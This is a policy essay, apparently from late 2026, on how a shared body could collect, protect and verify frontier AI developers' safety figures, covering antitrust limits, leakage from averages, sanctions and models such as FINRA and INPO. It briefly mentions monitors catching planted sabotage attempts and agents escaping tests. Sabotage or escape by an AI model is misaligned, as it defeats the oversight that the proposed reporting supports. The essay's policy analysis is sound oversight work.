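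No private body can promise immunity from prosecution or from lawsuits by victims. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the US Department of Justice (DOJ) pledged in a December memo to investigate and prosecute AI misconduct. Kolt and colleagues suggest a legal safe harbour for companies that take part in reporting, modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation. Some protection is reasonable because, as they argue, developers may test less thoroughly if they must disclose whatever they find.

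Auditors can check whether the bargain works. If they find 20 near misses in a sample of logs and the developer reported five, three quarters are going unreported. If reports fall suddenly while monitors keep blocking the same number of actions, that would also suggest underreporting.

### Why rivals' data raise competition law

American law forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information is not illegal in itself, and courts usually weigh its benefits against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. Sharing information can harm competition because companies that know each other's plans can stop competing without agreeing to.

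Developer A might plan to release a model in March because it expects Developer B to release one in April. If the body's figures show that B has halved the computing it uses for training, A can wait until June and save money. Its customers then get the new model three months later. People who think AI is moving too fast might welcome the delay, but competition law generally treats it as a harm. In a 1978 case, *National Society of Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers had to avoid competitive bidding to keep buildings safe.

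Sharing data through a neutral administrator can still break competition law. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes two recent appeals court decisions about software that recommends prices to competing sellers. In both, liability depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. Britain's competition authority is also investigating hotel chains over suspected information-sharing through a common data provider. An administrator of AI developers' data would pool non-public information by design, although it would not advise anyone on prices or release dates.

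For about thirty years, companies had a rule of thumb for such exchanges. In guidance for health care that other industries also followed, the DOJ and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for competition law, said that they would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages that met these conditions:

- A third party managed the survey.
- The data were at least three months old.
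- At least five firms contributed to each published statistic.
- No firm's data made up more than 25 per cent of the statistic by weight, and readers could not identify any firm's figures.

The DOJ withdrew this guidance in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. The DOJ considered it outdated and too permissive, partly because modern software can extract useful predictions from old or combined data.

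Frontier AI developers would have struggled to meet the conditions anyway. With three developers, at least one must have a third or more of any weighted total. Four would also be too few. Five could pass if they were nearly equal in size, but if their shares of research computing were 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 per cent, the largest would be well over the limit. A plain average would pass because each developer would have a weight of 20 per cent, but it would fail if one of the five stopped reporting. In August 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, declined to say whether four or five major laboratories were enough for healthy competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

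An exchange that failed the test was not automatically illegal, but the companies had to justify it on its facts, as all companies now must. The agencies also withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. AI Central's newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel* says they opened a public inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and took comments until May. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

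### What OpenAI and US officials said in 2026

The most relevant guidance still in use concerns cybersecurity. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, an article by lawyers, explains that a 2014 joint statement by the DOJ and FTC allowed companies to share technical details of threats, since these reveal little about prices, costs or plans. Incident warnings between AI developers fit this guidance well. The article treats exchanges about model capabilities, training investment and release timing as much closer to breaking competition law, so computing shares and scores for unreleased models would need more care than incident reports.

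The issue became prominent in September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of development. He wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that Lehane cited the airline industry as a precedent. Sam Altman also wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

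Aviation partly supports Lehane's view that competitors can share safety data. ASIAS includes dozens of airlines, restricts how they use the data and does not coordinate when they buy aircraft or open routes. Two days before Lehane spoke, the head of Cohere, a smaller competitor, had accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

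Officials were wary of an exemption but open to cooperation. In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the DOJ's antitrust division, said in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) that he would consider "creative solutions" while still acting against unlawful collaboration. Ferguson, speaking for himself, said in September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors.

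Stanley Woodward, who by then headed the antitrust division, was considering updating the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet any laboratory with a concern and said none had asked. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. Both accounts can be true if the companies went to other offices or contacted the DOJ after he spoke.

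*오픈AI "앤스로픽·구글 딥마인드와 AI 안전 협력 중"* (김) describes a Senate bill by Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Such an exemption would cover most incident warnings but probably not routine figures on computing or automation.

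Official tolerance would not stop private lawsuits. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development and so made subscriptions less valuable. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the complaint relies largely on the other companies' public support for Amodei's essay. That is fairly weak evidence of a binding deal, but monthly tables of each rival's training plans would give such plaintiffs much more evidence.

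The most practical protection for a new body is probably a business review letter, in which the DOJ states whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but several favoured such letters or other guidance. They were asked about competitors agreeing to slow down, which is a harder case, so a plan limited to safety data should have a better chance of avoiding a challenge. A letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, though courts may find agency guidance persuasive, according to Mondaq.

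### How an average gives away a competitor's figure

Combining figures protects companies less than it seems to. If *n* firms report and the administrator publishes their mean *m*, a firm that reported *x* can work out the total for all the others:

*nm* − *x*

Suppose three developers report the percentage of their research that AI leads, and the published mean is 22 per cent. The three figures add up to 66, so a developer that reported 26 knows the other two add up to 40. If only two developers had reported and the mean were the same, the figures would add up to 44, and that developer would know its rival reported 18.

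Three developers are also too few if one of them publishes its own figure, as Anthropic did with its 26 per cent. Each of the other two could then subtract Anthropic's figure and its own from the total to get the third. Corrections can also leak information. If five firms report and the administrator corrects the mean from 22 to 21, anyone can work out that the total fell by five points, probably because of a single firm. The median is no safer than the mean, since with three firms it is always one firm's exact figure.

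The administrator can make these calculations less useful in several ways.

| Method | What the firm that reported 26 learns | Cost to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Exact mean of three firms, at once | The other two add up to 40 | No individual figures |
| Same mean, a year later | The other two added up to 40 a year ago | The figure may be badly out of date |
| A range of 20 to 25 for the mean | The other two add up to between 34 and 49 | A rise from 20 to 24 is invisible |
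| Ten firms, of which seven small ones report 5 each | The other nine add up to 75 | The published mean is 10.1, which hides the leaders |

Delaying publication protects a company's future plans best, because old figures reveal less about what it will do next. But AI changes so fast that a long delay makes the figures much less useful. Anthropic's AI-led share rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, so a figure published a year late could have missed the whole rise. A three-month delay, however, may be too short to protect a company. Major models have appeared about every 110 days, so a three-month-old figure could still describe a product that competitors have not seen. Six months is a reasonable compromise for computing shares, provided that governments receive the exact figures immediately.

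Ranges suit figures that matter mainly when they cross some limit. They work poorly near the edge of a range, where a change from 24.9 to 25.1 looks large. A wider panel works only if outsiders cannot guess the added figures. In the last row, a developer that knows the seven small firms report about 5 each can subtract 35 from 75 and again get 40. ASIAS has less of this problem because it includes dozens of airlines, several of them large.

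Figures on safeguards need less of this protection. It does not help a company delay its own product or raise its prices to know that a rival's monitor catches only 40 per cent of planted sabotage attempts, so the administrator can publish such results with the developer's name once the developer has had time to fix the weakness. It should combine, delay or blur mainly the figures that reveal costs, capacity and plans.

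Before each publication, the administrator could give an outside statistician the draft tables and one developer's submission, and ask them to reconstruct the other developers' figures. If the estimates were close, the administrator would publish wider ranges or wait longer before publishing. The administrator should also check whether developers repeatedly postpone releases or cut safety spending soon after the figures come out, because they may be using the data to coordinate.

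## Giving the body authority, money and sanctions

A developer that dislikes the body's definitions or auditors may stop reporting. The consequences depend on the body's legal form. The body could be a private association that firms join by choice, a self-regulatory organisation that the law obliges them to join, or a state agency. The industry runs and pays for a self-regulatory organisation, and a public regulator supervises it.

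| | Private association | Self-regulatory organisation | Public agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must submit | Members, who can leave | Every firm in the business, because the law makes membership compulsory | Every firm that the law names |
| Who pays | Members, through dues | Members, through fees they cannot refuse | Taxpayers, or firms through compulsory fees |
| What follows refusal or a false report | Criticism or expulsion | Fines, suspension, or a ban from the business | Fines and orders, sometimes prosecution |
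| Who hears appeals | Whoever the members' contract names | An internal panel, then the regulator, then the courts | The courts, sometimes after an internal review |

Expulsion is a much stronger threat if a company must be a member to stay in the business. A company that leaves an ordinary trade association may lose little more than its seat at meetings.

An oversight body can take money from an industry without being controlled by it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a public agency that recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, and those companies have no vote on its decisions.

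### What FINRA can do to a broker

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, licenses their staff and monitors the markets for manipulation. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong, so a firm cannot avoid a rule it dislikes by resigning.

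Brokers themselves supply much of FINRA's information. They file their accounts, send in statistics on customer complaints every quarter, and must report their own serious violations within 30 days. FINRA can demand the records behind these reports and can bar anyone who refuses from the industry, without having to prove what the records would have shown. An AI body would need a similar rule, because a developer with failed tests to hide would rather dispute the body's right to see the records than defend the results.

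A broker can contest a FINRA penalty before a hearing panel, then an appeals council inside FINRA, then the SEC, and finally a federal appeals court. When the brokerage Alpine Securities sued, an appeals court ruled in 2024 that FINRA could not expel the firm through a fast-track procedure until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private AI body with the power to shut a developer out of the market would probably face the same objection, so its founders should provide for government review from the start.

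FINRA's critics think it is too lenient. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who says some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay a multimillion-dollar fine now and then "than devote the resources necessary to meet their compliance obligations". FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", as a warning to investors. It labelled none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that litigate over securities, so it may be inclined to find fault, but FINRA's not using the power for a year is still a warning sign.

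Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, that FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from the industry. They mention a continuing worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities. The LIBOR committee's minutes show how this could happen, as people who had represented trade associations reappeared as independents.

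### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 convinced American nuclear companies that an accident at one plant could threaten them all. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year, and every company that runs a U.S. commercial reactor belongs to it. About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes staff from other companies to examine and rate each plant. It shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives but not with the public.

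INPO cannot fine anyone or close a reactor, but its ratings affect operators because other organisations act on them. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the operators own, takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums, and federal rules require operators to insure their plants against damage. The NRC, which can close a plant, may read INPO's evaluations.

In March 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, for years without getting it to change. While the plant was still closed, INPO sent the company a scathing letter about its recovery plans, and the company's chairman and president soon left. INPO's criticism seems to have worked much better once a regulator's order was costing the company money.

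American reactors have become safer since then, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO's contribution is hard to measure. AI developers have a similar reason to cooperate, because a disaster at one company would probably bring restrictions on all of them. But most power companies in the 1980s served separate regions, so a utility lost no customers by teaching another to run its reactor better, whereas frontier developers sell to the same customers. Frontier developers also have no compulsory insurance and no regulator that can quickly shut them down. INPO's secrecy probably makes managers more candid, but it would be a serious drawback in a body meant to give the public reliable figures.

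### A chemical programme without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, responded later in the decade with Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. Members had to adopt the codes, but they assessed their own progress, and the association set no explicit penalties for falling short.

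King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme made its members pollute less. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register where American factories must by law report their releases of listed chemicals, and followed more than 3,000 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each release by the chemical's toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given industry would normally release, and scored each plant by how far above or below that amount it was. They needed this score because chemical plants in general were cutting their releases in those years, so a fall among members would have been weak evidence that the programme worked.

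The companies that joined were dirtier on average than others in the same lines of business, and after the programme began they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expense to others.

King and Lenox could not assign membership at random. The factories also reported their own releases, so a member that started counting more carefully would have appeared to get worse. However, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants. An explosion is expensive for the company that owns the plant, whereas neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution, so members may have followed the codes mainly where they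 benefited themselves. A voluntary AI association might work the same way. Developers would probably share warnings about agents that escape from tests, since these incidents embarrass the whole industry, but take less care over figures that only outsiders need.

The trade body later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. By then researchers had been able to test the original programme, because the law made members and non-members report to the same register. No comparable register covers AI developers, so a weak association could last for years before anyone could show that it was weak.

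### The American plans of 2026

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposes a standards body modelled on FINRA, under federal oversight and funded mostly by the industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. The body would set benchmark scores above which a model counts as "Frontier-class", and test such models for dangerous abilities in areas like hacking and biology. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

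Kahn reports the period as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's wording would allow a developer to hand over a model the day before its release. Hassabis also doesn't say who would decide whether the tests had proved effective. The body he proposes might even coordinate a slowdown among developers, which would raise the competition-law problem in its most difficult form.

Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar. According to the report, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The president had not yet reviewed the plan, and the regulator's funding, its methods of assessment and the SEC's role were unclear. Developers had reason to welcome the plan. In June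 the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had complained that government interventions were excessive.

The SEC oversees self-regulatory organisations in securities markets, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises one for futures firms, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises one that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid. Kahn, however, writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such organisations and oversee them. The grid standards were voluntary until a 2005 law made them compulsory, after a blackout in August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Forcing AI developers to join a body under the SEC would almost certainly need a new law too, because the SEC's authority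 concerns securities markets.

The administration's plan stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information, says that officials had drafted an executive order but that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang spoke out against new rules. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action.

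The three companies went ahead. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch a body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, define how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

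李 lists people whom the organisers had considered for senior posts. Two possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject well, but a rule against current ties to developers would disqualify Christiano as an independent member because of his board seat, and METR depends on developers for access. The organisers had not formally approached everyone on the list, so it is weak evidence of whom they will appoint. The authority was not expected to start by assessing models from Meta or most open-source developers.

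Reports differ on how far the work had got. The Straits Times describes the companies as "working on creating" a standards body and, in a caption, as "exploring" one. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that had come from Hassabis. None of the three companies appears to have announced a launch by early December, and until one does, it is safest to treat the authority as a plan. Hassabis, its best-known advocate, stopped running Google's AI work in August and became chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), though he says he will spend more time on policy.

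The White House accord went further than the standards authority in that companies have signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. They agreed to monitor their models, to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and to put an independent board committee in charge of the results. The accord creates no legal duties. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that it names no common auditor or testing method.

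On 3 December officials met the companies and set dates, which Reuters reports from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026 the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027 they committed to having minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee.

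The dates make it possible to check whether a company has kept its commitments, which the September text did not. But the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. Each company can also choose and pay its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. The auditor reports to the board committee, and neither the accord, as Mascellino describes it, nor the December dates commit a company to publishing the auditor's findings.

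Anthropic, OpenAI and eight other companies have signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with Canada and five other countries. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says that signatories agree to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and risks, and to allow some independent testing. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

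### What the EU can already demand

The European Union has the strongest powers over what developers report. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, document how they built them and report serious incidents. The European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can ask a developer for documents and information, run its own tests on the model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

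Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include ignoring a request for information and giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The EU's Court of Justice hears appeals and can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Suppose again that a false figure earns a developer €100 million and that the chance of detection is 15 per cent. Lying is then profitable unless the fine exceeds about €667 million. The maximum fine is €900 million for a company with a turnover of €30 billion, which would be enough, but only €300 million for one with a turnover of €10 billion. If better audits raised the chance of detection to 60 per cent, a fine above about €167 million would deter either company. The Commission may fine well below the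 maximum, so detection probably matters more than the percentage of turnover at which the law caps fines.

These powers do not amount to a shared body for data. The Commission requests information when it wants to check compliance with the Act, and it keeps trade secrets confidential. The Act does not require developers to report quarterly on how much of their research AI does or how much computing power they give to safety. It also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, and may apply less fully to models that developers use only for their own research.

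| Scheme | Status in early December 2026 | Tests of models | Data that firms report about themselves | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's proposal | Essay | Yes | Encourages model cards, with no audit of them | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails |
| Administration's plan | Stalled | Yes, method unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | No announced launch | Sets standards, might also run tests | Rules for incident reports, accreditation of auditors | Not set out |
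| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Each firm and its own auditor | Auditor checks controls, no common figures | None |
| Paris call | Signed, voluntary | Some independent testing | Promise to disclose capabilities and risks | Unclear |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes | Documents, incidents, answers to requests | Fines and orders |

Most of these schemes therefore concentrate on testing models. Among the American ones, the planned authority comes closest to covering self-reported data, because it would write rules for incident reports. None provides for regular, comparable figures on AI-led research or safety computing. That omission is strange because the plans are modelled on FINRA, which relies heavily on what brokers report about themselves. A test before release also cannot show how a company uses a model internally in the months before offering it to anyone else.

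### Whether the industry should run the body

Supporters of an industry body think it would be quicker and better informed than a government. Hassabis wants to update the tests perhaps every quarter. The people who know how to write them mostly work in the private sector, which hires nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). The private sector also owns nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

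The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's own evaluator, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Kahn reports that its director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its original choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. According to 李, some people planning the new authority doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests. They have a stake in that conclusion, but an agency with this much turnover at the top would struggle to run several audits a year.

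But governments can sometimes act quickly. Britain began regulating LIBOR less than a year after the Barclays case. A law can also require firms to report while leaving the definitions, which need frequent changes, to a technical body. Speed is therefore a good reason to let experts write the definitions, but not to let the industry decide on penalties. A public agency could also use compulsory fees from developers to hire more of the experts it now loses to them.

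Hatheway draws almost the opposite lesson from the concentration of talent. She argues that nobody can really enforce anything if the only people able to check AI systems work for the companies that make them. She would use public and philanthropic money to fund independent research institutes at universities and non-profits. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded evaluation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them. Nader Henein, a Gartner analyst whom Kahn quotes, goes further, saying that "self-regulation is not viable".

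Henein's claim is too broad. FINRA and INPO are industry bodies, and both have real influence over their members, though each has a public regulator behind it. Responsible Care had no penalties of its own, and no regulator enforced its codes. These three records suggest that an industry body can do useful work if members face serious consequences for refusing to cooperate, but will probably disappoint if they face none. As currently planned, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would at first resemble Responsible Care more than FINRA.

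Even some of the companies behind it want more than a voluntary scheme. Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) states OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety requirements, and The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, also favours a public regulator. It would let the government use emergency powers when existing standards could not keep up with a threat, subject to prompt review by a judge.

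The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understands the practical case for starting with a voluntary system, but Kahn quotes him saying "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. Electricity grid standards became compulsory only after a disaster, and without a fixed date for the change, an AI body might also stay voluntary until a disaster happens. Its charter could include a clause making membership compulsory after two years unless Congress votes otherwise, but only Congress could make that clause binding.

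Nguyen and colleagues think a body like FINRA could work if its founders get the design right at the start. Their conditions apply to self-reported data as well as to tests:

- Money from AI companies should not pay for writing the standards. Companies can pay for shared testing equipment and software, while institutions that serve the public interest carry out the evaluations.
- Agreements should run for several years and combine funding with access, including access to models that the company uses only internally, so that it cannot quietly withdraw either.
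- The body should settle how it will handle classified findings before it has any.
- Evaluators should have stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, so that evaluation is not merely a step towards a job at a developer.
- Early results should carry a warning that they are provisional, and the body should certify a developer's continuing processes instead of a single test on a single day.
- Allied governments and public-interest organisations should have seats from the beginning.

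The condition on access is the most important for an administrator that collects figures, because without records it can only repeat what the developer told it. The condition on funding is hard to meet, because donors may own shares in AI companies and a government could withdraw its funding. The body would at least have to apply the same disclosure rules to its donors as to its committee members.

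A government could also license several private bodies and let each developer choose one. The bodies would compete on cost and quality. But developers would have a strong incentive to choose the most lenient body, and figures from different bodies might no longer be comparable. A single administrator is better for shared data, even if several firms carry out the audits.

### Paying for it, and punishing false figures

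Suppose the body needs $100 million a year and charges developers in proportion to their revenue, so that the largest pays $40 million. If that company can leave at short notice, it can threaten to withdraw 40 per cent of the budget while the committee is considering its case. A reserve equal to one year's spending would replace the lost fees for two and a half years. The body could also collect three years' fees in advance and keep them if a member left.

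If writing the definitions costs $10 million of the total, the body needs to raise only that amount from public or philanthropic sources to meet Nguyen and colleagues' funding condition. Fines should not go to the body, which would then gain from finding violations, or to its other members, which would then gain from a rival's penalties.

Without a law, the body would have to rely mainly on a contract with its members. Each developer could deposit $50 million, which it would forfeit if independent arbitrators found that it had deliberately submitted a false figure. If the chance of detection were 60 per cent, the expected loss would be $30 million, enough to deter a lie worth less than that but not one that let a company release a major model early. The contract should also require a year's notice before a member can leave, and let the body finish any case it has opened.

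With a law behind it, the body could divide the decisions roughly as follows.

| Breach | Response | Who decides | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late submission | Public notice with a new deadline | Administrator | Oversight committee |
| Careless error | Correction and an extra audit at the developer's expense | Oversight committee | Independent panel |
| Refusal to show records | The figure loses its verified status, and the regulator may impose a fine | Independent panel, then the regulator | Courts |
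| Deliberately false figure | A fine above the expected gain, and referral of individuals to prosecutors | Independent panel, then the regulator | Courts |

Appeals need their own deadlines, because at the recent pace of releases a developer could bring out three more major models during a year-long case. The panel could rule within 30 days, and meanwhile the administrator would publish the figure labelled "disputed". A developer could then defend itself without delaying disclosure of the problem until the model no longer matters.

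Outsiders could judge the body's authority by how it treats its largest member. They should worry if penalties fall only on small developers, if the largest keeps paying fines for the same fault, or if the budget shrinks after an unfavourable finding. A long period without penalties is harder to interpret, since it could mean that everyone is honest. The repeat audits would help show whether they are.
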